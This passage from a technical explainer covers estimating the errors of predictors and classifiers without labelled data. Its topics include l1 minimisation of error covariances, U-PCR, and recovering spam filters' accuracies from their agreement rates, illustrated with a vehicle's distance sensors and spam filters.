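with each variance and each covariance counted once. This is *l1 minimisation*, after the mathematical name for such a sum. Searching directly for the solution with the fewest non-zero entries would mean trying a huge number of combinations. The smallest sum often has few non-zero entries too, and a standard linear program can find it.

They suggest that enough predictors will make any set of errors sparse enough, since the ratio of equations to unknowns, 1 − 2/(M + 1), approaches 1. But the ratio rises with M whether or not the errors are sparse. For example, if fog affects half the sensors, it will still affect half of them when there are a hundred.

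### How many predictors sparse recovery needs

Suppose that one pair of predictors has a positive error covariance and all the other covariances are zero. The most tempting wrong answer lowers k for those two predictors by a small amount t. The terms of the sum then change as follows:

- The pair's two error variances each fall by 2t, which saves 4t.
- The pair's covariance falls by 2t, which saves another 2t.
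- The 2(M − 2) covariances between the pair and the other predictors change from 0 to −t, which costs 2(M − 2)t.

The sum changes by 2(M − 5)t, where M is the number of predictors. With four predictors the sum falls, so the minimisation gives a wrong answer even with unlimited data. With five, the right and wrong answers have equal sums, and with six or more, the right answer has the smaller sum. Other changes in k do not alter these thresholds.

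This failure occurs with the vehicle's four sensors. The absolute values in the true solution add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19, while those in the answer that halves the cameras' error variance add up to only 18.

Part of the problem is that the sum includes the variances, which nobody expects to be zero. This favours answers that shrink the variances and add small negative covariances. If the engineer adds up only the covariances, five predictors are enough. With four, two answers tie, because a covariance of 1 between the network and the radar fits as well as a covariance of 1 between the laser and the cameras.

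Larger groups require more predictors outside them. If g predictors share the same positive covariance, lowering k for the whole group subtracts g(g + 1)t from the sum and adds g(M − g)t. The correct solution therefore has the smallest sum only if at least g + 2 predictors are outside the group. When fog affects three optical sensors equally, the vehicle needs five sensors that fog does not affect. If the sum leaves out the variances, it needs four, which is a simple majority.

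### Elevation maps

Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz tried the method on maps made from the four photographs of the Californian desert. Matching each photograph to every other gave 12 maps. They discarded one pair of maps whose elevations differed by more than a metre everywhere. The remaining ten maps gave 45 equations in 55 unknowns. They averaged over 940,010 points, each covering a square 38 centimetres wide.

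They compared the results with those of a *correlated-pair model*, which uses their earlier assumption that maps from different pairs of photographs have uncorrelated errors. That model has 15 unknowns for ten maps, and Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz note that it can be solved with as few as three photographs.

| Photographs | Error variances, l1 (m²) | Error variances, pair model (m²) | Correlation, l1 | Correlation, pair model |
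|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.044, 0.046 | 0.048, 0.053 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.056, 0.056 | 0.054, 0.054 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| A and D | 0.036, 0.031 | 0.041, 0.036 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| B and C | 0.114, 0.108 | 0.115, 0.108 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C and D | 0.100, 0.085 | 0.104, 0.089 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The minimisation recovered the five pairs of maps made from the same photographs without being given the pairings. In an earlier draft by Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz, the largest correlation between maps from different pairs is 0.21, about half the smallest correlation within a pair. They call this self-consistency "strong evidence" that the reconstruction is correct. It is good evidence about which maps share the most error, but weaker evidence about the size of the errors, because they had no surveyed elevations to compare the variances with, and an error common to all ten maps would leave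 the table unchanged.

The small disagreements in the table probably arise because some maps from different pairs have correlated errors. If the pair model were exactly right, ten maps would be more than enough for the minimisation to reproduce it, and sampling noise should be small with so many points. The minimisation gave lower variances than the pair model for seven of the ten maps and found some negative covariances. Errors in the maps could cause both, but so could including the variances in the sum.

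A second test used four photographs of a forest in North Carolina, taken with an ordinary digital camera. Two colour bands gave 20 maps in all. The minimisation again found the strongly correlated pairs. The error variance was about 2 square metres, compared with about 0.1 in the desert.

Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz also reduced the area over which they averaged, to see how detailed a map of the errors could be. In a patch of about 5 by 5 points, the minimisation estimated a correlation of 30 between two maps' errors, although no correlation can exceed 1. In a patch of 10 by 10 points, no impossible values appeared. Errors in these maps remain correlated over about five points, so the smaller patch contains little more than one independent error per map. The larger patch contains only about four, so its estimates must be very noisy even though none of its correlations exceeds 1.

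In 2019, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested the same kind of method on ten simulated regressors and a million pixels, with the true errors known. They recovered all 55 error variances and covariances without specifying in the algorithm which were the variances, which are normally the largest. A plot shows the recovered values next to the true ones, including the small error variance of the one precise regressor. This tests the method more directly than the desert maps do, but under favourable conditions, since there were plenty of predictors and data.

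### Finding a biased predictor

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues apply the same principle to constant biases. The differences between the biases determine them only up to a common shift, so they choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute biases. This is equivalent to assuming that the median bias is zero.

Suppose that the laser reads 2 metres long and the cameras and the network are unbiased. The absolute values of the biases, 2, 0 and 0, add up to 2. Shifting the biases down by 2 gives 0, −2 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 4, so the minimisation correctly identifies the laser as the biased sensor. It fails in the case described earlier, in which the laser is unbiased and the cameras and the network share a bias. If both read 2 metres long, the absolute values of the true biases, 0, 2 and 2, add up to 4, while those of −2, 0 and 0 add up to 2. The minimisation therefore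 picks the laser again, and a vehicle that acted on the result would recalibrate or switch off its only unbiased sensor.

With five predictors, the method can identify two that share a bias. Two biased predictors are less of a problem if they err in opposite directions. If the cameras read 2 metres long and the network 2 metres short, the unbiased laser is the median, and the method gives all three biases correctly. Two biases in the same direction can make the method fail even if they differ in size. If the cameras read 0.5 metres long and the network 2 metres long, the method treats the cameras as unbiased and gives the laser a bias of −0.5 metres.

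Offsets also affect the covariances unless the analyst removes them first. In the desert data, the two maps made from photographs A and C initially had error variances of about 0.10 square metres and a correlation of 0.77. After Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz removed each map's average offset relative to the collection, the variances fell to 0.054 and the correlation to 0.57. An offset of about 21 centimetres shared by both maps would account for both changes. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz stress that such an offset is relative to the other maps, so removing it can make a combined map more precise but less accurate.

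### The comparison with error-correcting codes

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare this reasoning to the error-correcting codes that computers use to store or send data. The simplest code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value. The receiver can recover a 1 if 1 1 1 arrives as 0 1 1, but wrongly decides on 0 if two copies flip and 0 0 1 arrives. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, they point out that every code has more than one possible decoding. Codes work in practice because well-made hardware makes a few flips much more likely than many.

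The mathematics of the two cases is alike, but the comparison relies on faults being rare and unrelated. Engineers can measure how often a memory chip flips a bit, and they can arrange the stored bits so that one physical fault rarely damages several copies. Predictors often lack this protection. If the cameras and the network learned from the same wrong labels, a shared bias is more likely than a fault in the laser alone, so the majority should not be trusted. The designer of a code can also choose how much its valid messages differ, whereas someone combining predictors can only add more or choose ones that fail for different reasons.

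As with codes, it is safer to use the same equations only to detect errors, without trying to correct them. A threefold code can correct one flip, or detect up to two if the receiver only checks whether the copies agree. Similarly, if three predictors have different average outputs, at least one of them is biased. A vehicle could respond to that disagreement by checking its sensors against a known distance, and use the result to decide which sensor is wrong.

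## Using what is known about the distribution of the answers

A vehicle cannot look up the true gap at a given moment, but its engineers may know how gaps are distributed on a given road. Suppose a roadside survey found that the gaps have a mean of 30 metres and a variance of 100 square metres. These facts can replace some of the assumptions about errors, provided they still hold when the vehicle uses them.

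### A known mean and a known variance

If the true gaps average 30 metres, each predictor's bias is its average output minus 30. The differences between predictors alone can't determine these biases. If the laser averages 30 metres while the cameras and the network both average 32, the laser is unbiased, but choosing the smallest set of biases that fits the differences would have wrongly identified it as the biased one. The estimate is less precise than a check against a wall because the gaps vary. With data from 1,000 independent moments, the estimate of the laser's bias has a standard error of √(101/1,000), or 0.32 metres.

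*Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* (Dror, Nadler and colleagues, 2017) uses the known variance of the answers as a rough test of accuracy, since an accurate predictor's outputs must vary about as much as the answers do. More exactly, the error variance is at least the square of the difference between the standard deviations of the outputs and the answers. If the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 4 metres and the true gaps have one of 10, the network's error variance is at least 36. Matching variances are little evidence of accuracy, because a predictor that output the true gaps in random order would have exactly the right mean and variance but an error variance of 200.

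Knowing the variance of the true values helps much more if every predictor has the right scale and its errors are unrelated to the true values. If that variance is 100, the variance of each output is 100 plus its error variance, and the covariance of two outputs is 100 plus their error covariance. Subtracting 100 gives every error variance and covariance, with no assumption about which errors are independent. This also reveals shared errors. When fog adds the same error, with a variance of 25, to all three estimates, the differences between them do not change, but their covariances rise from 100 to 125.

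However, the laser's error variance is now calculated as a small difference between two large numbers, 101 and 100. Estimating it to within 10 per cent takes about two million independent items, compared with 5,100 for the difference method. Any mistake in the assumed variance of the true gaps also shifts the estimate by the same amount. If the traffic changes and that variance rises to 125, the outputs will have the same variances and covariances as in fog, and the vehicle's computer will report a common error that does not exist.

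### Estimating the error of a single predictor

The likelihood method of Donmez and colleagues needs the whole distribution of the answers and a model of the errors with only a few unknown parameters, but it works even for one predictor.

In their model for regressors, the output is θ × (answer − noise), where θ is an unknown scale factor. The answers and the noise are Gaussian, and the analyst must supply the noise variance τ². The mean squared error is then

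θ²τ² + (1 − θ)² × (average squared answer)

Suppose τ² is 4 and a predictor's outputs average 27 metres with a variance of 84. Both figures fit a θ of 0.9, which gives a mean squared error of 0.81 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 13 square metres. The model can detect a wrong scale, but not a sensor that has become noisier. If θ is 1 and the noise variance rises from 4 to 13, the estimated error rises only from 4 to 4.1. Donmez and colleagues also describe a model that assumes the scale is correct and estimates the noise. They tested the regression method only on simulated data.

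For a classifier with two labels, suppose first that it is equally accurate on both. Let p be the *prevalence* of the first label, meaning the share of items for which it is correct, and let s be the share of items to which the classifier gives the second label. Then

accuracy = (p − s)/(2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and s is 0.375, the accuracy is 75 per cent. The formula fails when p is 0.5, because then a classifier of any accuracy outputs each label half the time.

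If the accuracy differs between the labels, we have two unknowns but only one equation. Donmez and colleagues show that a second population with a different prevalence provides the second equation. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients at one hospital have a disease and 30 per cent at another, and that a classifier flags 17 and 31 per cent of them. The flagged share rises by 14 percentage points when the prevalence rises by 20, so the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by 14/20, or 70 percentage points. The false alarm rate must then be 10 per cent and the detection rate 80 per cent. This assumes both rates are the same at the two hospitals.

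Donmez and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They trained classifiers on 300 reviews of one product type to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then applied them to the other types. The error rate on the training reviews differed from the true rate by 22 to 30 percentage points. Estimates made for each classifier separately, using the known 75 per cent share of positive reviews, were off by 4 to 8 points. Joint estimates for all the classifiers were worse, off by 8 to 10 points, because they assumed conditional independence, which did not hold. It is hard to explain why the separate estimates did so well, because the test allowed a classifier's accuracy to differ between positive and negative reviews, and a single known share of positive reviews is not enough to determine both accuracies.

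### When the assumed distribution is out of date

Suppose that the prevalence in the classifier example has risen from 0.75 to 0.80, but the analyst still uses the old figure. A classifier that is 75 per cent accurate now outputs the second label on 35 per cent of items, and the formula gives an accuracy of 80 per cent, so the classifier seems to have improved although only the items have changed. Assuming a prevalence of 0.65, which is 0.15 too low, would give an accuracy of 100 per cent, while assuming 0.95, which is 0.15 too high, would give 67 per cent. Donmez and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations, where assuming a prevalence too close to one half did more harm than assuming one too far from it.

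The vehicle has the same problem in rush hour. If the average gap falls from 30 to 20 metres, all its predictors appear to have developed a bias of −10 metres. Three sensors are unlikely to fail by the same amount at once by chance, but a knock to a bracket they share would shift their readings in the same way as the change in traffic.

### Measuring errors from the best possible predictor

Dror and colleagues' method requires only the mean and variance of the answers, and assumes no particular shape for any distribution. It addresses a problem that distance sensors rarely have, which is that predictors with the same information can all be wrong together, violating the assumption of independent errors. For example, no model that predicts flight delays from the timetable alone can foresee a late fuel truck.

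They therefore measure each predictor against the best possible one, g, which outputs the average answer for all items with the same features. After removing the known mean and the biases, they write predictor i's output as g + h_i, where h_i is its deviation from the best. Let g2 be the variance of g. It lies between zero, when the features are useless, and the variance of the answers, when they determine the answer completely. Let a_i be the average product of h_i and the answer, which is negative for a predictor that pulls extreme values towards the middle. Multiplying out the covariance of two outputs gives

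C_ij = g2 + a_i + a_j + average of h_i × h_j

Dror and colleagues assume that the last term is zero for every pair, which is plausible only for predictors close to the best. If two predictors both halve every departure from the mean, each deviation is −g/2, and the last term is a quarter of g2 rather than zero.

Three predictors give three equations for a1, a2 and a3, but g2 is a fourth unknown. More predictors do not help, because raising g2 by 2 and lowering every a_i by 1 leaves all the sums unchanged. Each candidate value of g2 leads to a different set of errors, through

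mean squared error of i = variance of answers − 2(g2 + a_i) + C_ii

In the vehicle whose cameras read 10 per cent low, C12 and C23 are 90 and C13 is 100. The distances fully determine the answers, so the true g2 is 100.

| Value used for g2 | Laser | Cameras | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (true value) | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 93.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 80 | 21 | 25 | 29 |

The first row matches the difference method. In general, substituting the solution for a_i shows that each predictor's error is the difference method's estimate plus the difference between the variance of the answers and g2. This added amount is the error that even the best predictor would make. Because it is the same for every predictor, g2 affects their absolute accuracy but not their ranking.

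To choose g2, Dror and colleagues use the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the outputs. Its entries are the weights, with squares adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the outputs varies most. They prove that when all the predictors are close to the best one, these entries are nearly proportional to the values g2 + a_i. Changing g2 adds the same amount to all these values, which changes their ratios. They pick the value of g2, between zero and the variance of the answers, for which the ratios fit the eigenvector best.

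For the vehicle, this gives a g2 of 93.5 even with unlimited data, and that 6.5 per cent error makes the laser's estimated mean squared error more than seven times too large. The method is much better suited to separating feasible problems from hopeless ones. Dror and colleagues make no prediction if the estimated g2 is below about a tenth of the variance of the answers.

### Weighting the predictors

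The best weights give every predictor's error the same covariance with the error of the weighted average. If one predictor's covariance were lower, shifting a little weight to it would reduce the average's error variance. When errors are uncorrelated, the covariance for predictor i is its weight times v_i, so the weights must be proportional to 1/v_i. This rule gave the laser about 73 per cent of the weight.

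For correlated errors, let M be the table of average products of the predictors' errors. The expected squared error of a combination with weights w_i is the sum of w_i × w_j × M_ij over all i and j, which *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) writes as w′Mw. The errors include each predictor's bias, so M reflects shared biases as well as shared noise. The best weights are the row sums of the inverse of M, scaled to add up to 1.

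Suppose the shared bracket gives the laser and the cameras an error covariance of 1. The best weights are then 0.9 for the laser, 0 for the cameras and 0.1 for the network, which give an error variance of 0.90. Inverse-variance weights would give 1.00, no better than the laser alone. If the covariance is 1.5, the cameras' weight becomes −0.23, because subtracting part of their reading cancels some of the laser's error. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* warns that negative weights can be unstable, since they rely on an accurate estimate of the covariance.

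Uncertainty in the estimated weights adds to the error variance of the combined forecast. For two predictors, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the added variance as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. The best weights for the laser and the cameras give an error variance of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights, so estimated weights are better than equal weights if the weight's standard error is below 0.3. For two predictors with error variances of 4 and 5, the standard error must be below about 0.06.

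Economists call the frequent success of plain averages the forecast combination puzzle. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), which uses a survey of professional forecasters, the supposedly optimal weights did slightly worse than the mean, even though past outcomes were available to estimate them. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), equal weights are exactly optimal when the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of the error covariance matrix, that is, when the sum of a predictor's error variance and its covariances with the others is the same for every predictor.

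U-PCR, the method of Dror and colleagues, avoids inverting a covariance matrix. When all the predictors are good, their outputs are nearly identical, and inverting the matrix would turn small errors in the estimated covariances into large errors in the weights. U-PCR instead makes the weights proportional to the leading eigenvector, adding the second one if it accounts for over a tenth of the total variance. The result is stable but close to a plain average. In the vehicle, the leading eigenvector would give weights of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.34, with the largest going to the network, the worst of the three predictors.

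### Excluding the worst predictors

With correct weights, an inaccurate predictor whose errors are independent doesn't need to be excluded, because it gets little weight. Exclusion matters when the weights are nearly equal. For example, dropping one of ten unbiased predictors with uncorrelated errors improves their plain average if the dropped predictor's error variance is more than about 2.1 times the average error variance of the other nine.

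U-PCR excludes a predictor if its estimated covariance with the answer, g2 + a_i, is less than a third of the largest or less than 5 per cent of the variance of the answers. It then repeats the whole calculation with the remaining predictors. If four or fewer are left, it takes their plain average.

### How well U-PCR worked

Dror and colleagues trained ten regression algorithms on each of 18 prediction tasks, repeating this with 20 random splits of the data. U-PCR had a lower average error than both the mean and the median on 11 tasks, tied with the better of them on four, and did worse than the mean on two. On the last task, predicting time spent in extramarital affairs, it made no prediction. This was correct, since even the best linear combination, fitted using the answers, left 92 per cent of the variance unexplained.

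The table gives mean squared errors as a share of the variance of the answers:

| Task | Best linear combination | U-PCR | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of flights from Austin | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Simulated data (Friedman 3) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Video conversion time | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Power plant output | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Delays of flights from New York JFK | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
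| Delays of long-haul flights | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

On the two tasks where the mean did better, U-PCR's results also varied far more between splits. On another simulated task, its error was 0.13 even though one of the ten regressors had an error of only 0.03, which shows how little extra weight it gives to an outstanding predictor.

Dror and colleagues also used predictions from twelve models that other people had entered in a public competition. The models predicted the concentrations of four proteins in cancer cells, on about 2,500 instances. U-PCR beat the mean and the median on three of the four proteins. The best single model was about as accurate as U-PCR, but nobody could have known in advance which model that was.

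In another test, six neural networks located people, dogs and cats in images by predicting the four coordinates of a box around each. Tenzer, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Regression*, repeated the test with 16 networks and a revised method. The revised method had a lower error than the mean for six of the 12 combinations of object and coordinate, an equal error for three and a slightly higher error for three. These differences were at most 1.4 per cent of the variance. The median was clearly worse for all 12 combinations.

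### What later work has added

The revised method needs only an upper limit on the variance of the answers, and allows a few pairs of predictors to have correlated deviations. Tenzer and colleagues prove that the data determine the solution with the fewest correlated pairs if there are fewer than (M − 1)/2 of them, which means at most one pair with five predictors and four with ten. To check whether such pairs are rare, they correlate the difference between two predictors with the difference between two others, as in the check with four predictors. Their check therefore also misses any shared errors that the four-predictor check misses.

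The revised method matched or beat both the mean and the median on 13 of 17 tasks according to the published table, though the figure in the text is 12. A version that assumed uncorrelated deviations did worse than the mean on 11 tasks. This seems to contradict the 2017 results, which relied on the same assumption. The most likely explanation is that the earlier method excluded bad predictors, a step missing from the 2022 algorithm. For flights from Austin, the plain mean had an error of 0.58 in both papers, but U-PCR's error rose from 0.46 in 2017 to 0.61 in 2022. For flights from JFK, U-PCR's error fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and varied much less, so excluding predictors appears to help a lot on some tasks but occasionally cause large errors on others.

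Afshar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data*, try to identify groups of predictors that share errors. They treat each group as noisy copies of one hidden model and find the groups from the covariances of the outputs. Their method handles continuous scores for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a gene raises the risk of autism. Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu (2023), in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training*, show why groups matter even for the median. If two of three algorithms are identical, the median is always their output, whatever the third produces. In simulations with equally accurate predictors, maximum likelihood worked best when enough was known about the error correlations, but a rule that reduces the influence of large groups did better when there was little training data.

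## Estimating classifiers' error rates from their agreements

We can estimate the accuracy of three spam filters from how often they agree, much as the vehicle's computer estimates the errors of its three distance sensors. The equations differ because a filter outputs a label rather than a number.

### Why labels need different equations

If spam is coded as +1 and ordinary mail as −1, a filter's error is −2 when it misses spam, +2 when it flags ordinary mail and 0 when it is right. Subtracting one filter's output from another's still cancels the true label. But each email has only one wrong label, so two filters that are both wrong about an email always make the same error. Their errors therefore have a positive covariance even when the filters are conditionally independent, meaning independent given whether the email is spam.

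Suppose that half of all emails are spam and that three conditionally independent filters correctly label 90, 80 and 70 per cent of both spam and non-spam. The difference method would estimate their error rates as 11, 15 and 23 per cent instead of 10, 20 and 30, no matter how many emails they labelled.

A single error rate may also hide a filter's failure to catch spam. If 20 per cent of emails are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 80 per cent accurate. Each filter therefore needs two figures, its accuracy on spam and its accuracy on ordinary mail. With three filters, there are seven unknowns, the six accuracies and the prevalence of spam.

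### Accuracies from covariances

A filter's *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on spam and its accuracy on ordinary mail. Let g be twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so that g is 0 for a filter that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A filter's average output is higher on spam than on ordinary mail, and the difference works out at 2g. If two filters are conditionally independent, their outputs covary only because both averages change when the kind of email changes. For a prevalence p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the product of the two differences:

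C12 = 4p(1 − p) × g1 × g2

In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proved that, for any number of classifiers, the covariance between any two of them is the product of one factor for each of the two classifiers and one for the class balance. The class-balance factor is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0.36 when one class makes up 90 per cent of the items.

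In the example, the classes are balanced and the filters have g values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The covariances are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To get back from the covariances to the accuracies, we can use the same combination as in triple collocation:

g1² = C12·C13/C23 = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

This gives a g1 of 0.8 and a balanced accuracy of 0.9. The corresponding formulas give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two filters.

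The square root could also be negative. Values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 produce the same covariances, but would mean that the filters are right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. Parisi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. The method can still handle one classifier that does worse than chance among good ones, because its covariances with the others are negative.

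If the prevalence is unknown, the covariances give only the classifiers' ranking. If 90 per cent of the mail is ordinary, someone who assumed balanced classes would estimate balanced accuracies of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62, which are in the right order but much too low.

The most accurate classifier's error rate is again the hardest to estimate. With 1,000 emails and classes known to be balanced, the standard errors are about 2.5 percentage points for the best filter, 2.1 for the middle one and 1.9 for the worst. With correct labels, they would be 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4. To match that precision without labels takes about seven times as many emails for the best filter and 1.6 times as many for the worst.

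### Recovering the prevalence from third moments

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed that the prevalence can be found from a third-order moment. A quantity that takes two values is symmetric around its average if both values are equally common, and skewed otherwise. The classifiers' outputs inherit this skew. If T is the average product of three classifiers' outputs, after subtracting each one's average, then

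T = 8p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × g1 × g2 × g3

Combining this with the three covariances eliminates the g values:

p(1 − p) = C12·C13·C23/(T² + 4·C12·C13·C23)

Now suppose that 20 per cent of emails are spam and the filters are as accurate as before. The covariances are 0.307, 0.205 and 0.154, and T is 0.147. The formula gives p(1 − p) = 0.16, so p is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the filters beat chance, a positive T means that spam is the rarer class, so p is 0.2.

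The remaining unknowns follow from r, the share of emails that a filter flags:

accuracy on spam = r + (1 − p)g

accuracy on ordinary mail = 1 − r + pg

The best filter flags 26 per cent of emails, so its accuracy is 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.9 on spam and 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.9 on ordinary mail.

This calculation is less reliable when the classifiers are weak. Halving every g cuts the covariances to a quarter and T to an eighth, while the sampling noise stays about the same. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which uses estimated error rates to correct unreliable annotations, warns that the variance of the correction can increase greatly when an annotator behaves almost the same way on both classes.

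Jaffe and colleagues also use the accuracies to combine the classifiers. Parisi and colleagues weight each vote by g, which is nearly optimal only if all the classifiers are close to chance. The best weight for a classifier that is equally accurate on both classes is the logarithm of its odds of being right. If the best filter were 95 per cent accurate, the combination with these weights would always follow it and so would also be 95 per cent accurate. With weights of g, the other two could outvote it, and accuracy would be 92 per cent. Jaffe and colleagues compared the two rules on 19,000 simulated telescope events, caused by either gamma rays or background, using ten classifiers each trained on 200 examples. Jaffe and colleagues' weights raised balanced accuracy by about 2 per cent on average and were better in all 30 repetitions.

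### Eight vote counts and two mirrored solutions

Three filters can vote on an email in eight ways, so eight counters are enough to record everything these methods use. The table shows the counts for 5,000 emails, of which 1,000 are spam, but only the last column is observable.

| Votes of filters 1, 2 and 3 | Spam | Ordinary mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam, spam | 504 | 24 | 528 |
| spam, spam, ordinary | 216 | 56 | 272 |
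| spam, ordinary, spam | 126 | 96 | 222 |
| ordinary, spam, spam | 56 | 216 | 272 |
| spam, ordinary, ordinary | 54 | 224 | 278 |
| ordinary, spam, ordinary | 24 | 504 | 528 |
| ordinary, ordinary, spam | 14 | 864 | 878 |
| ordinary, ordinary, ordinary | 6 | 2,016 | 2,022 |

Each total is an equation in the seven unknowns. The first is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 528. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues eliminated the six accuracies algebraically, which left a quadratic equation in the prevalence, p. For these counts it is p² − p + 0.16 = 0, with solutions 0.2 and 0.8. The closed formula in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) contains the same covariances and third-order moment as the method of Jaffe and colleagues, so the two agree for three classifiers. Jaffe and colleagues interpret the results as estimates of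 a population's properties from a sample, whereas the vote-count solution describes only the emails counted, and is exact if the filters' errors are exactly independent among those emails.

The two solutions are mirror images. In the second, 80 per cent of the emails are spam and the filters are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. In general, a filter's accuracy on spam in one solution is 1 minus its accuracy on ordinary mail in the other. (The 2020 paper by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues swaps the two accuracies but omits the subtraction from 1, which would not reproduce the counts.)

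No amount of unlabelled data can rule out the mirror solution. To rule it out, Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers have a balanced accuracy above 0.5. Knowing which class is rarer also works. For example, in one of Corrada-Emmanuel's datasets, the classes are people who earn more than $50,000 a year and people who don't, and the high earners are reliably the minority.

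Majority voting, the obvious alternative, gives wrong estimates here even though the filters' errors are independent. It labels 1,294 emails as spam, or 26 per cent instead of the true 20. Filter 1 disagrees with the majority on 272 of them, so it seems to catch 79 per cent of spam when it actually catches 90. Filter 2 seems to catch 83 per cent and would look like the best of the three. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that majority voting always returns plausible figures, so its user gets no warning when they are wrong.

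### Agreement rates

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, work directly with how often classifiers agree. Two classifiers with two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a12 = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2e12

where e1 and e2 are their error rates and e12 is the share of items that both get wrong. If the errors are independent, e12 is e1 × e2, and the equation becomes

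2a12 − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2)

The three pairs of filters agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of emails. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, the same as the covariances with balanced classes, so they give the same accuracies. These equations do not involve the prevalence.

Corrada-Emmanuel calls this solution incorrect because it rests on an impossible factorisation. The objection is sound when error rates differ between classes. Suppose two conditionally independent filters each miss 30 per cent of spam and wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary mail, and 20 per cent of emails are spam. Each filter is wrong on 10 per cent of all emails, so the factorisation predicts that both are wrong on 1 per cent. The true figure is 2 per cent, because both make more errors on spam. The factorisation holds if at least one filter in each pair is equally accurate on both classes.

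Platanios and colleagues then drop the independence assumption. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, including the rates at which each pair, each trio and all four are wrong together. They count 11 agreement equations, but only seven are independent. For instance, the rate at which three classifiers all agree is always (a12 + a13 + a23 − 1)/2, so it adds no information beyond the pairwise rates. Many solutions fit the equations, so Platanios and colleagues choose the one whose joint error rates are closest to the products of the individual ones, with every individual error rate below 50 per cent.

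They tested this on NELL, a system that learns from web pages which noun phrases name cities, fruits, rivers and so on. Each of four classifiers judged the phrases from one kind of evidence: spelling, accompanying adjectives, accompanying verbs or surrounding words. In 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, the estimated error rates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with 2.82 points for the three-classifier solution that assumes independence.

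The classifiers' errors were far from independent. On average, their joint error rates differed from what independence predicts by about eight times the predicted value. But even strong dependence has a small absolute effect when errors are rare. If two classifiers are each wrong on 2 per cent of items, independence predicts that both will be wrong on 0.04 per cent, and nine times that is still only 0.36 per cent. The method did less well on a harder task, telling from brain scans which of two passages of a novel a person was reading. Its error-rate estimates were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

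The meaning of the labels can provide further constraints. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use rules such as "nothing can be both a city and a fruit". If the classifiers put a phrase in both categories, at least one of them must be wrong. Logic alone also gives some bounds on accuracy without assuming independence.

### Signs of dependence

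Errors shared by two classifiers distort the estimates, as they do for regressors. If the classes are balanced and filters 1 and 2 have an error covariance of 0.02 on each class, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, C12 rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The estimated accuracies become 93, 82 and 69 per cent instead of 90, 80 and 70, so the method overestimates the two filters that share errors and underestimates the third.

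Strong dependence can produce impossible results. Under conditional independence, the product of the three covariances can't be negative, because each g appears in it twice. A clearly negative product therefore means the assumption has failed. Corrada-Emmanuel lists other impossible results, including complex numbers and accuracies below 0 or above 1, and uses them to reject groups of classifiers that are too dependent.

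An irrational square root in the solution of the quadratic also shows that the classifiers' errors were not exactly independent in the dataset. The prevalence among 5,000 emails must be a whole number divided by 5,000, and a solution with an irrational root cannot be such a fraction. This test detects violations of exact independence almost perfectly, but it has little practical use because even classifiers that err independently will almost never have errors with exactly zero covariance in a finite sample. In the experiments of Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, the root was irrational every time, even when the estimates were good.

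They therefore suggest comparing all four trios that can be formed from four classifiers. Each classifier belongs to three trios, so it gets three estimates of each of its accuracies. They conjecture that if the estimates from all the trios agree, the errors within each pair and trio must be uncorrelated.

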